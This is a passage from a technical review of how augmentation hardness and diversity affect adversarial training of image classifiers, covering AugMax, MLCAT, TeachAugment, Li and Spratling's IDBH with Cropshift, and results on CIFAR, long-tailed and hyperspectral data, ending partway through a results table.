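Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, set out to combine hardness and diversity in one augmentation. They started from an earlier method called AugMix, which runs three chains of one to three random operations on the same image, averages the three results with random weights, and blends the average with the original. AugMax still chooses the operations, their strengths and the length of the chains at random, but it searches for the worst way to mix the results:

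$$m^*, w^* = \arg\max_{m,\, w}\; L\big(\theta,\, g(x;\, m, w),\, y\big)$$

Here g produces the mixed image, w holds the three chains' weights, which add up to 1, and m, between 0 and 1, sets the blend with the original. The search starts from random values and takes up to ten gradient steps (five on ImageNet), stopping as soon as the network misclassifies the image. The training loss averages the losses on the original and AugMax images and adds a penalty if the network's predictions for different versions of the image disagree.

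The argument that hardness and diversity are complementary is based on a plot of a network's internal features. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of images from three classes, using a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only flips and shifts. Clean images formed three tight clusters with empty space between them. AugMix widened the clusters but put very few images near the boundaries between classes. PGD crowded the images into a small region around the boundaries. AugMax images were both spread out and close to the boundaries.

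The network had trouble fitting such varied images, and AugMax alone improved only slightly on AugMix. Wang and colleagues traced this to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's features to a standard range using the mean and variance of the whole batch. This works poorly when clean and heavily altered images share a batch. Their replacement, DuBIN, splits each layer's channels in half. It applies batch normalization to one half, with separate statistics for clean and augmented images, and instance normalization to the other. Instance normalization rescales each image by its own statistics, which removes much of the difference in color and style between images. The layer then rejoins the halves.

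AugMax targets natural corruptions, not adversarial attacks. The main tests use standard image sets with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, noise and weather effects:

| Corrupted test set | Network | Standard augmentation | AugMix | AugMax with DuBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNeXt29 | 71.70% | 89.08% | 92.11% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNeXt29 | 47.76% | 65.37% | 68.86% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | 23.91% | 36.85% | 38.67% |
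| ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | 30.91% | 34.58% | 35.01% |

On both CIFAR sets, the gain over AugMix was largest for ResNeXt29, which has the most capacity of the three networks tested. Part of the gain comes from DuBIN. On CIFAR-100-C, a Wide ResNet-40-2 scored 64.56% with AugMix, 65.02% with AugMix and DuBIN, and 66.35% with AugMax and DuBIN, so the search for the worst mixture accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.8 points gained.

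The only adversarial test was an attack that tries ten rotations and shifts of an image and keeps the most damaging one. Accuracy under this attack was 63.20% with AugMax and 54.30% with AugMix. Wang and colleagues report no results under PGD or AutoAttack, and gains against corruption may not extend to these attacks. In their comparison on CIFAR-100, PGD adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 48.46% to 47.71% and clean accuracy from 77.99% to 60.94%.

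### MLCAT: raising the loss on easy images

In adversarial training, the attack is supposed to keep every image hard. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, point out that it stops doing so as the network becomes more robust. Late in training, many images have a small loss even after the attack, and experiments in which they removed images by loss led them to blame some of these for robust overfitting. Discarding the small-loss images would shrink the training set, so their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps them and raises their loss. For each batch, it does the following:

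1. It attacks every image with PGD-10 and computes the loss ℓᵢ on each attacked image.
2. If ℓᵢ is at or above a threshold ℓ_min, it leaves the loss as it is.
3. If ℓᵢ is below the threshold, it replaces the loss with a larger, adjusted one.
4. It averages all the losses and updates the weights.

The threshold for "small loss" is 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4.0 for CIFAR-100. At these cross-entropy losses, the network gives the correct class a probability of 22% on CIFAR-10 and 1.8% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 10% and 1%. "Small loss" therefore includes almost any attacked image on which the network does clearly better than guessing, not just the easy ones.

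Yu and colleagues tried two ways of raising the loss. Loss scaling multiplies a small loss by ℓ_min/ℓᵢ, which raises it to the threshold ℓ_min. The factor also multiplies the gradient, so an image with a loss of 0.1 gets 15 times its normal influence on the weights. According to Yu and colleagues, this stops the network from fitting easy images closely because the factor acts like a higher learning rate for those images, making the steps too large for the network to settle.

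Weight perturbation adapts the 2020 method of Wu and colleagues, but computes the shift in the weights from only the small-loss images instead of the whole batch. MLCAT then uses the loss of those images at the shifted weights. This raises their loss overall, but does not guarantee that each image reaches the threshold. Neither form of MLCAT changes the images beyond the usual attack.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was as follows:

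| Network and method | PGD-20, best → last checkpoint | AutoAttack, best → last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, plain adversarial training | 52.29% → 44.43% | 47.99% → 42.08% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, loss scaling | 56.90% → 56.87% | 28.12% → 26.93% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, weight perturbation | 58.48% → 57.65% | 50.70% → 50.32% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, plain adversarial training | 55.57% → 47.37% | 52.13% → 46.09% |
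| Wide ResNet-34-10, loss scaling | 64.73% → 63.94% | 35.00% → 34.51% |
| Wide ResNet-34-10, weight perturbation | 62.50% → 61.91% | 54.65% → 54.56% |

Loss scaling does far worse than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, although it appears to be a large success under PGD-20. Yu and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to a known weakness of networks trained with rescaled losses, and say that they built this version only to test what causes robust overfitting. It is weak evidence even for that purpose, because a network whose robust accuracy peaks at 28% has much less accuracy to lose to overfitting. On CIFAR-100, loss scaling lowered even the best PGD-20 accuracy of PreAct ResNet-18, from 28.01% to 20.09%.

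Weight perturbation performs much better, raising PreAct ResNet-18's best AutoAttack accuracy by 2.7 points and almost removing the late decline. But most of this improvement probably comes from perturbing the weights at all, rather than from targeting small-loss images. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the 2020 weight-perturbation method reached 49.94% at its best checkpoint and 49.69% at its last, and this targeting added 0.8 and 0.6 points respectively.

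In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) reran the weight-perturbation version five times on a ResNet-18 and got similar results. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.43% at the best checkpoint and 49.96% at the last, compared with 48.04% and 42.64% for plain adversarial training. The method also reduced overfitting on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. As intended, fewer training images had low losses by the end of training, with about 20% below 0.5, compared with more than 40% in plain adversarial training.

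Clean accuracy was lower in the rerun than in the original experiment. Yu and colleagues report 84.77% at the last checkpoint, the same as for plain adversarial training. Hameed and Buesser found 81.78%, 2.6 points below their own baseline.

Experiments by Yu and colleagues support making easy images harder, but only up to a point. They varied the threshold from 0, which is plain adversarial training, to 3.0. As it rose, the gap between the best and last checkpoints shrank steadily, but robust accuracy improved only up to a threshold of about 1.5 and then fell. At high settings, training could collapse. They conclude that the adjustments themselves harm robustness and help only when limited to images with a small loss. When they lowered the loss on those images instead, robust accuracy fell and the overfitting continued.

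### Maximum loss can mean unrealistic or repetitive images

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues warned that an unconstrained search for a high loss would erase the images. Suzuki (2022) notes in *TeachAugment* that such augmentation often produces black or noisy images unless it is constrained. Pixel attacks avoid this problem because their perturbation budget is too small to erase an object, but rotations and brightness changes have no such built-in limit.

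The search can also reduce variety. If one policy has the highest loss, maximizing the loss exactly means using that policy every time. The distribution over policies then has zero entropy, so the samples cannot literally be both as hard and as varied as possible.

Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) tested exact maximization in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*. After every epoch, they computed the loss over the whole training set under every available policy and used the policy with the highest loss in the next epoch. Rotation, inversion and brightness made up more than half of the operations chosen, and 77% of the strengths were in the top two of ten levels. Test accuracy fell about a point below a baseline with Cutout on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Choosing one operation at random raised accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100.

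Adversarial AutoAugment used the top two levels less than 30% of the time and chose fairly evenly among the operations. Blaas and colleagues conclude that it doesn't really maximize the loss, and conjecture that it works because its policy network is noisy and makes the augmentation gradually harder. In the ImageNet ablation by Zhang and colleagues, learned policies beat random ones by a point, which is evidence against the stronger claim that random policies would do just as well. The two results don't directly conflict, because Blaas and colleagues ran no ImageNet experiments and used at most two copies of each batch instead of eight.

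Each method has its own protection against these failures:

- Adversarial AutoAugment limits every operation to a moderate range of strengths and adds a small penalty when the policy network's choices become too uniform. Zhang and colleagues report that mild strengths kept a considerable share to the end of training.
- AugMax searches only over the mixing weights. The random choice of operations preserves variety, and the search can do no more than blend the images it produces. Stopping at the first misclassification also keeps the search well short of the maximum.
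- MLCAT leaves the image within the attack budget and acts on the loss or the weights. Its threshold limits which images it affects.
- TeachAugment, Suzuki's method, maximizes the loss of the network in training minus the loss of a second "teacher" network, which can be a running average of the first one's weights. An unrecognizable image raises both losses, so the search gains nothing by producing one.

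AugMax did worse when its search was less restricted. Wang and colleagues also built AdvMax, which searches over the strengths of the operations as well as the mixing weights. A ResNet-18 trained with AdvMax reached 38.65% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, ten points below the same network with only standard augmentation and far below the 64.02% of AugMax with DuBIN. AdvMax also included an attack that warps the image, which may explain some of the drop. Letting the AugMax search continue until the third misclassification lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 90.67% to 90.21%. Wang and colleagues describe their combination of hardness and diversity as heuristic and say that better trade-offs may exist.

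A teacher network is a more principled way to restrain the augmentation, but the gains were modest and depended on the loss used in the search. On CIFAR-100, TeachAugment lowered the error of a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 18.4% to 17.4%. With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which gives almost no gradient when the network is confident, the error was 18.7%, slightly worse than the baseline.

### What later work has kept

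Later work by a different group from the one behind AugMax also supports the idea that the attack becomes too weak for the network late in training. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain robust overfitting as a loss of balance between the attack and the weight updates. In their runs, robust overfitting began whenever they cut the learning rate and did not appear if they never cut it. Smaller steps let the network fit fine details of the attacked training images that don't carry over to test images. Strengthening the attack after the cut reduced the overfitting, but so did cutting the learning rate more gently and changing the training objective to make close fitting harder.

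They did not find that stronger attacks are generally better. Robust overfitting grew as the training budget rose from 0 to about 10/255, then shrank as the budget rose further to 20/255. Later work mainly treats MLCAT as one of several remedies. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), for example, lists it as a method that favors large-loss data, alongside reweighting, weight smoothing and weight perturbation.

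*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) weakens the appeal to the min-max objective by showing that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy loss need not cause an error. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 11% and every other class at most 10%, so the prediction is still right, but the loss is 2.2. The second gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.7. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example.

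Robey and colleagues instead have the attack maximize the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. They try each wrong class in turn and keep the perturbation with the largest margin, while the network still trains on cross-entropy. This gave robustness comparable to standard adversarial training, without robust overfitting. The method still trains on the worst case but defines it by margin instead of loss, so a high loss is no longer enough to make a sample useful.

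The evidence is strongest against the claim that models learn the most from the hardest samples. Li and Spratling found that robust accuracy falls when augmentation is too hard, and Lee and colleagues report that adversarial training fits the hardest images only by memorizing their labels.

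## The view that diversity should be high and hardness balanced

Li and Spratling (ICLR 2023) agree with Wang and colleagues, who developed AugMax, that augmented images should be as varied as possible, but disagree with them about hardness. In Li and Spratling's experiments, harder augmentation raised robust accuracy up to a limit, usually while reducing clean accuracy, and beyond that limit both fell. The limit depended heavily on the network's capacity, so they suggest tuning an augmentation policy's hardness to each network.

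*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) had already proposed something similar. It argues that a network of limited capacity has trouble with heavily transformed images because adversarial training is already demanding. Its method, DAJAT, therefore trains on one simple augmentation of each image and several complex ones. The complex augmentations add diversity, and the simple one keeps training close to the kind of images the network will be tested on. Li and Spratling went further by trying to vary hardness and diversity one at a time.

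### The hardness experiment

Li and Spratling trained the thin Wide ResNet-34-1 on CIFAR-10 with one transformation at a time, using each of the 12 they had calibrated at up to seven levels of hardness. They trained each network for 200 epochs against PGD-10, measured robust accuracy under PGD-50, and averaged the results over five runs.

To hold diversity fixed, they used the versions of Cutout and Cropshift that act in one fixed place throughout training.

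The network was trained on the augmented version of an image half the time and on the original the other half, so training was milder than it would have been with augmented images alone. At level 4, the reference network's robust accuracy is about 30% on augmented images and 46.93% on originals. The average is 38.5%, which gives a hardness ratio of 1.22, only slightly above that of level 2. Even at level 7, the ratio calculated this way is about 1.5, slightly below that of level 4 applied every time.

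### Three phases

As hardness increased, robust overfitting shrank for most transformations, while clean and robust accuracy at the end of training went through roughly three phases:

| Hardness | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rises | Rises | Shrinks |
| Moderate | Falls | Rises | Shrinks |
| High | Falls | Falls | Keeps shrinking |

Only some transformations, such as Cropshift at levels 1 and 2, went through the first phase. For the others, clean accuracy began to fall immediately. Li and Spratling's evidence for the third phase comes from a separate experiment with stacked augmentations. The single transformations in the first experiment may not have been hard enough to show the third phase clearly, since half of the training images were originals.

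Their explanation starts from the idea that adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient. For a small attack budget, a first-order approximation shows why:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \;\approx\; L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon\, \lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unattacked image. The second adds up the size of the loss gradient at each pixel value, so it is large when small changes to the pixels can raise the loss a lot. The network has to keep both terms low with the same limited capacity.

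With mild augmentation, the network has spare capacity and benefits from the more complex data. As the augmented images move further from the originals, the mixture of the two becomes harder to fit under the gradient penalty, and clean accuracy falls. Robust accuracy can still rise at this stage because the network overfits less, so its resistance to attack carries over better to test images. Eventually the loss of clean accuracy outweighs this benefit.

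The trade-off is easier to see if robust accuracy is split into two factors:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times s$$

Here s is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. If clean accuracy is 80% and s is 55%, robust accuracy is 44%. An augmentation that lowers clean accuracy to 78% and raises s to 58% increases robust accuracy to 45.2%. If clean accuracy instead falls to 72% with the same rise in s, robust accuracy drops to 41.8%.

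When training images are too easy, the network can fit their attacked versions closely, including details that don't help on new images, and s falls late in training. When they are too hard, the network doesn't fit even the ordinary images well, and clean accuracy falls. Other researchers explain the damage from very hard images differently, for example by memorization.

### Stacked augmentations

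The second hardness experiment tested whole augmentation pipelines on the same thin network. Li and Spratling started with flip and pad-and-crop, then added Cutout with an 8-pixel or a 10-pixel patch. The last two pipelines added AutoAugment or TrivialAugment, each with a 16-pixel Cutout patch. This time the network always trained on augmented images, and they measured robustness with AutoAttack because they had found that AutoAugment could make PGD overestimate it.

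Their main results include four of these five pipelines. The last column here is s, calculated from the other two:

| Pipeline on Wide ResNet-34-1, last checkpoint | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Correct images that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip and pad-and-crop | 78.96% | 43.84% | 55.5% |
| With 8-pixel Cutout | 78.41% | 44.43% | 56.7% |
| With AutoAugment and 16-pixel Cutout | 74.93% | 43.28% | 57.8% |
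| With TrivialAugment and 16-pixel Cutout | 73.37% | 41.92% | 57.1% |

The pattern fits Li and Spratling's explanation. AutoAugment and TrivialAugment make correct predictions slightly more resistant to attack, but they also reduce the number of correct predictions before any attack. The baseline's robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.55 points, so the small gain from Cutout and the small loss from AutoAugment could both be noise. TrivialAugment's loss of 1.9 points is less likely to be noise.

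On PreAct ResNet-18, the same two pipelines helped. AutoAugment left clean accuracy at 84% and raised the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack from 50.6% to 58.0%. TrivialAugment raised that share to 59.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. The larger network therefore had ample capacity for a pipeline that was too hard for the thin one, and it also had far more overfitting to reduce. The best setting for CutMix differed between the networks too. CutMix draws its mixing proportions from a distribution with a parameter α, and of the values tried, 0.1 worked best on the thin network and 0.25 on PreAct ResNet-18.

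This experiment doesn't separate hardness from diversity, because later pipelines in the series contain more transformations and are therefore both harder and more varied. Li and Spratling reply that diversity raises both clean and robust accuracy, so it can't be responsible for a decline in either. This is a reasonable defense of their explanation of the third phase, as long as diversity also helps in pipelines this hard. But more diversity also reduces overfitting, so it could also have caused the reduction in overfitting seen here. They also ranked the pipelines by the number and strength of their components, without measuring a hardness ratio for each.

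### Three kinds of diversity

The diversity experiments returned to single transformations and PGD-50, and tested type, spatial and strength diversity in turn.

| What they varied | Robust overfitting | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type: a pool of 0 to 10 transformations | Shrank | Rose | Rose |
| Position: fixed or moving Cutout and Cropshift regions | Shrank dramatically | Rose at almost every level | Rose at almost every level |
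| Strength: from level 4 alone to levels 1–7 | Shrank for Cutout, Cropshift and Rotate | Rose for the same three | Rose for almost all transformations |

The type diversity experiment covered hardness levels 1, 2 and 3, and enlarging the pool of augmentations helped more at the higher levels. The full pool of ten did well even at level 3, although three of the augmentations, Color and both translations, did not help when used alone at that level.

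There are two reasons for caution. Going from no transformation to one adds hardness as well as diversity, so only the later steps test diversity alone. Also, a large pool of color and shape changes resembles AutoAugment, whose benefit tests with PGD had overestimated, so this result needed a check with AutoAttack more than the other two diversity results did.

The effect of position is probably the most convincing, because the fixed and moving regions remove the same number of pixels. Hardness may still differ somewhat, since a fixed patch in a corner hides mostly background, while one in the middle hides part of the object. Each run draws its own position, so averaging over five runs evens out only some of this variation.

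Strength diversity had the weakest effect. Only Cutout, Cropshift and Rotate showed a significant change in overfitting or robust accuracy, and Li and Spratling do not explain why. One possible reason for Cutout is that a patch that changes size uncovers some pixels that a constant patch would hide in every augmented copy, but this can't explain the benefit for Rotate. Clean accuracy improved for more transformations, which is less surprising because a strength range that starts at level 1 includes images very close to the originals.

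### Growing pools on long-tailed CIFAR-10

Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, tested type diversity under AutoAttack, but on long-tailed datasets, which have many images of a few classes and few images of the rest. In their main version of CIFAR-10, the largest class has 50 times as many training images as the smallest.

They combined adversarial training with the balanced softmax loss, which is designed for data with uneven class sizes. During training, this loss adds the logarithm of each class's image count to that class's score, so the network's own scores do not need to favor the common classes. They augmented the images with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations from a list of 14, all at one preset strength.

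They first trained a ResNet-18 with each operation on the list alone. Only Contrast improved robust accuracy. Three operations clearly lowered it: Solarize, which inverts bright pixels; AutoContrast, which stretches an image's brightness range to the maximum; and Equalize, which evens out the distribution of brightness. They then drew random pools of 2 to 14 operations, five for each size, and robust accuracy rose steadily with pool size.

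In a further test, they removed the three harmful operations and added them back:

| RandAugment pool | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.89% | 31.78% |
| The 11 other operations | 67.80% | 32.12% |
| Those 11 and one harmful operation | 67.60–68.57% | 32.51–32.76% |
| Those 11 and two harmful operations | 68.36–68.53% | 33.02–33.49% |
| All 14 | 70.86% | 34.24% |

Operations that did harm on their own helped when combined with others, which is good evidence that variety matters. Over five runs, RandAugment as a whole raised average robust accuracy from 31.65% to 34.12%, a gain well above the standard deviations of about half a point.

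It is less clear that the gains come from the number of operations. The first 11 operations added only 0.3 points, while the last three, Solarize, AutoContrast and Equalize, added 2.1. These three may contribute a kind of variation that the others lack. The experiment with random pools can't settle this, because a larger pool is also more likely to contain them.

Hardness was not constant either. Yue and colleagues kept RandAugment's strength setting the same but, unlike Li and Spratling, did not match the operations for hardness. A pool with only Solarize may do badly because it solarizes every training image, so a larger pool may help by solarizing fewer images as well as by adding variety.

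The study also supports the claim that hardness should be balanced. RandAugment worked best at a moderate strength (a setting of 8), and stronger transformations lowered robust accuracy. Mixup and CutMix worked best at small values of α, but larger Cutout patches generally did better than smaller ones. Training for 100 epochs instead of 80 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 32.92% to 34.24% with RandAugment and made almost no difference without augmentation.

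Model capacity affected the gains here as well. AutoAugment raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9 points on ResNet-18 (from 31.78% to 33.69%) and by 4.4 points on the much larger Wide ResNet-34-10 (from 32.80% to 37.15%).

### Where augmentation did not help on long-tailed data

Yue and colleagues write that augmentation improves robustness with few exceptions. They tested nine training methods with and without it, on two networks and on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the numbers of methods whose AutoAttack accuracy rose:

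| Dataset and network | Augmentation added | Methods that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RandAugment | 4 of 9 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | AutoAugment | 7 of 9 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | AutoAugment | 8 of 9 |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-34-10 | AutoAugment | 9 of 9 |

On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, augmentation lowered robust accuracy for most methods. With plain adversarial training, RandAugment lowered clean accuracy by five points and raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.14 points, roughly as Li and Spratling's account predicts for a network near its limit. AutoAugment raised the wider network's clean accuracy by 3.8 points and its robust accuracy by 4.6 points. The comparison isn't exact because the two networks were trained with different augmentations.

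On CIFAR-10, adversarial weight perturbation did worse with augmentation on both networks, falling from 29.53% to 28.73% on ResNet-18 and from 30.06% to 27.81% on Wide ResNet-34-10, possibly because weight perturbation already makes the training set harder to fit, so training can tolerate less added hardness from augmentation. But the same combination helped on CIFAR-100.

Policies designed for adversarial training did no better than the general-purpose ones. IDBH, which Li and Spratling based on their own findings, reached 31.24% on long-tailed CIFAR-10, slightly below the 31.78% without it. Hardness that suits balanced CIFAR-10 may not suit a dataset with far fewer images. DAJAT's AutoAttack accuracy was 26.27%, against 26.41% for TRADES, the method it builds on, although Yue and colleagues describe DAJAT as improving robustness.

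*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) again found overall gains from RandAugment and AutoAugment on long-tailed CIFAR-100, but the rare classes didn't always benefit. Adding RandAugment to RoBal, an older method for long-tailed data, raised AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint from 16.78% to 17.02% but lowered clean accuracy on the rarest classes from 18.4% to 15.8%.

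### Hyperspectral images

Hyperspectral images, which researchers use to map crops, soil and buildings from the air, record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands for each pixel instead of the three colors in an ordinary photo. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same pair of experiments on these images in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*. They kept 11 operations and left out Posterize, Solarize and Equalize, which do not suit hyperspectral data.

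The results were similar. When each operation was used alone, only Contrast noticeably improved clean accuracy, and only Rotate improved robust accuracy, though slightly. With random pools of 2 to 11 operations, robust accuracy rose steadily as the pool grew, and clean accuracy rose with some fluctuation. Since Solarize and Equalize were absent, the benefit of a larger pool can't depend entirely on them.

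But single operations may also have been at a disadvantage because they were applied twice. The version of RandAugment that Zhang and colleagues describe applies two operations to each image, drawn at random from the pool. If the pool contains only rotation, the image is rotated twice and may turn twice as far. Larger pools would then differ from single operations in hardness as well as diversity.

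With the full pool, accuracy under PGD-50 rose by 2.5 to 36.6 points for all six specialized networks on all four datasets. In one case it rose from 73.98% to 97.40%, less than a point below clean accuracy. Results this good under PGD should be checked with AutoAttack, given how AutoAugment's gains shrank on CIFAR-10.

Mixup, Cutout, CutMix and AugMix all add variety but gave unsatisfactory results on these images. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they break up the spatial structure of the scene. More variety is useful only if the augmented images keep the information that the network needs to classify them.

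*The Power of Many* (2025) reports that combining augmentations improves robustness outside standard adversarial training. Random Erasing, which covers a random rectangle of the image, gave 19.18% accuracy under PGD alone and 33.58% with AugMix. The paper also finds that much of the robustness credited to augmentation comes from soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes. RandAugment's accuracy under a one-step attack was 6.37% with ordinary labels and 43.48% with soft ones. The effect may be smaller in adversarial training, but Mixup and CutMix also soften labels, so their gains do not come only from more varied images.

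### Larger networks and better starting points

Li and Spratling ran their controlled experiments on a single thin convolutional network, trained from random weights. Work on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another, suggests that the right hardness depends on more than a network's size, and that a much larger network won't necessarily tolerate much harder augmentation.

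Vision transformers depend on heavy augmentation in ordinary training, but *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that weaker augmentation worked much better in adversarial training. Together with other changes to the training setup, weaker augmentation improved robust accuracy by 3.84% over the usual heavy recipe. The paper suggests that strong attacks already make training difficult enough. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) also judged RandAugment too difficult for these networks, but found that a suitable combination of augmentations improved robustness. It adopted CutMix and Mixup as its default.

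The starting weights can change how much augmentation works for a network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), adversarial training of a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, failed with heavy augmentation when it started from random weights. When it started from a well-trained ordinary classifier, it could use RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix from the first epoch, and both clean and robust accuracy rose significantly. This worked even for small models and short training runs, although transformer-like designs that keep the same resolution throughout needed longer training before heavy augmentation helped.

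## Cropshift and IDBH, a fixed recipe with tuned hardness

Li and Spratling turned their findings into an augmentation policy called IDBH, short for "Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness". It applies a random sequence of changes to every training image, with probabilities and strengths that stay fixed throughout training. To adapt it to a network, they try a range of settings and keep the one with the highest robust accuracy. Its one new component is Cropshift, which replaces pad-and-crop.

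### Cropshift step by step

Cropshift has a single setting, the total number of rows and columns to remove. On a 32 × 32 image with a strength of 8, it works like this:

1. It divides the 8 at random between columns and rows, for example 3 columns and 5 rows.
2. It divides each number at random between opposite edges. The 3 columns might be 1 from the left and 2 from the right, and the 5 rows might be 4 from the top and 1 from the bottom. This leaves a region 29 pixels wide and 27 high.
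3. It puts this region at a random place on a black 32 × 32 background. With 3 spare columns and 5 spare rows, there are 4 × 6 = 24 places where it can land.

Pad-and-crop with a 4-pixel border amounts to shifting the image by up to 4 pixels along each axis, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible results. The part it trims also determines where the rest goes. If the image loses 3 columns on the left, everything else moves 3 pixels to the left and a black strip fills the right edge. Cropshift makes the two choices separately, so it can trim all four sides at once or leave the remaining region where it was. Counting every way to trim the image and place the remainder, a strength of 8 allows 3,333 results. (The published pseudocode, read literally, leaves out some extreme positions and allows about 1,100.)

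Cropshift also gives finer control of hardness. At a strength of 8, it removes between 240 and 256 of the image's 1,024 pixels, however it splits the cut between rows and columns. Pad-and-crop with a 4-pixel border removes anywhere from 0 to 240. Raising Cropshift's strength by one removes roughly another 3% of the image, so hardness can be raised in small steps. Hardness still varies somewhat at a given strength, because removing 8 columns from one side may cut into an object that removing 4 from each side would spare.

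### The four layers of IDBH

IDBH applies four layers in a fixed order, an arrangement that Li and Spratling adapted from TrivialAugment:

- **Flip** usually acts with a probability of one half.
- **Crop** applies Cropshift. For PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it draws a strength from 1 to 10 and acts with a probability of 10/11. This is the same as drawing from 0 to 10 with equal chances, for an average strength of 5.
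- **Color or shape** picks one of nine transformations and then draws a strength for it.
- **Dropout** applies Random Erasing, whose rectangle varies in both size and proportions, unlike Cutout's fixed square.

The color-or-shape layer has two versions, one favoring color and the other shape. The color version gives a probability of 1/8 to each of six changes: color saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness, AutoContrast and Equalize. The remaining quarter goes to rotations of up to 10 degrees and mild shears. Brightness and contrast never fall below half their normal level, which rules out the most distorted images. The shape version gives 60% of the probability to shears and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Li and Spratling prepared both versions because earlier work on ordinary training had found that different datasets benefit from different kinds of change.

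They tuned the layers together because the hardness of the final image depends on all of them. A crop that works well on its own may be too hard once Random Erasing has removed another third of the picture. Joint tuning can also reach a given hardness with more variety. Raising Cropshift's strength from 4 to 8 makes images harder and increases the number of possible results from 259 to 3,333, whereas doubling the angle of a rotation adds hardness but no variety. They therefore kept the color-or-shape layer fairly weak, which left room to add hardness through the other layers, particularly Cropshift.

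### Searching 80 settings

The search covered eight strength ranges for Cropshift, with upper limits from 5 to 12, and both versions of the color-or-shape layer. It also covered five options for Random Erasing, which was either turned off or erased a rectangle of up to 33% or 50% of the image, half the time or always. That makes 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 settings, and testing each one takes a full adversarial training run.

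*AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023), a paper on a later method that learns its augmentation policy during training, reports that the whole search takes 412.83 hours on an A100 GPU for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. That is about five hours per setting. The runs are independent, so they can be split across several GPUs. Li and Spratling also suggest skipping any setting harder than one already found to be too hard.

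These are the settings they selected:

| Dataset and network | Flip | Cropshift strength | Color or shape | Random Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-1 | Half the time | 1–5 | Mostly color | Never |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18, "weak" | Half the time | 1–10 | Mostly color | Up to 33%, half the time |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18, "strong" | Half the time | 1–10 | Mostly color | Up to 33%, always |
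| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | Never | 1–8 | Mostly shape | Up to 50%, always |

The setting for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, doesn't use flips, probably because most digits are no longer valid when mirrored. The thin Wide ResNet-34-1 did best with much milder augmentation than PreAct ResNet-18 did, as expected for a network with less capacity.

Two of the selected settings are at the edge of the search grid, so better ones may lie outside it. The thin network's setting has the mildest crop range and no erasing, and SVHN's has the heaviest erasing.

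Li and Spratling mention no separate validation set for the search, and they picked each run's best checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy on the test set. If they also compared all 80 settings on those 10,000 test images, the best setting's score is probably a little too high, but this bias is unlikely to explain a gain of two points or more.

### Results on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet

The table compares IDBH with the baseline augmentation. The CIFAR-10 results for PreAct ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-34-10 use the strong version of IDBH. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

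| Dataset and network | Augmentation | Clean accuracy, best → last checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best → last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-1 | Baseline | 78.37% → 78.96% | 45.11% → 43.84% |
| | IDBH | 79.07% → 79.20% | 46.15% → 45.65% |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | Baseline | 82.50% → 83.99% | 48.21% → 42.46% |
| | IDBH | 83.96% → 84.92% | 50.74% → 49.99% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | Baseline | 85.90% → 86.63% | 53.42% → 48.22% |
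| | IDBH | 88.61% → 89.12% | 55.83% → 54.01% |
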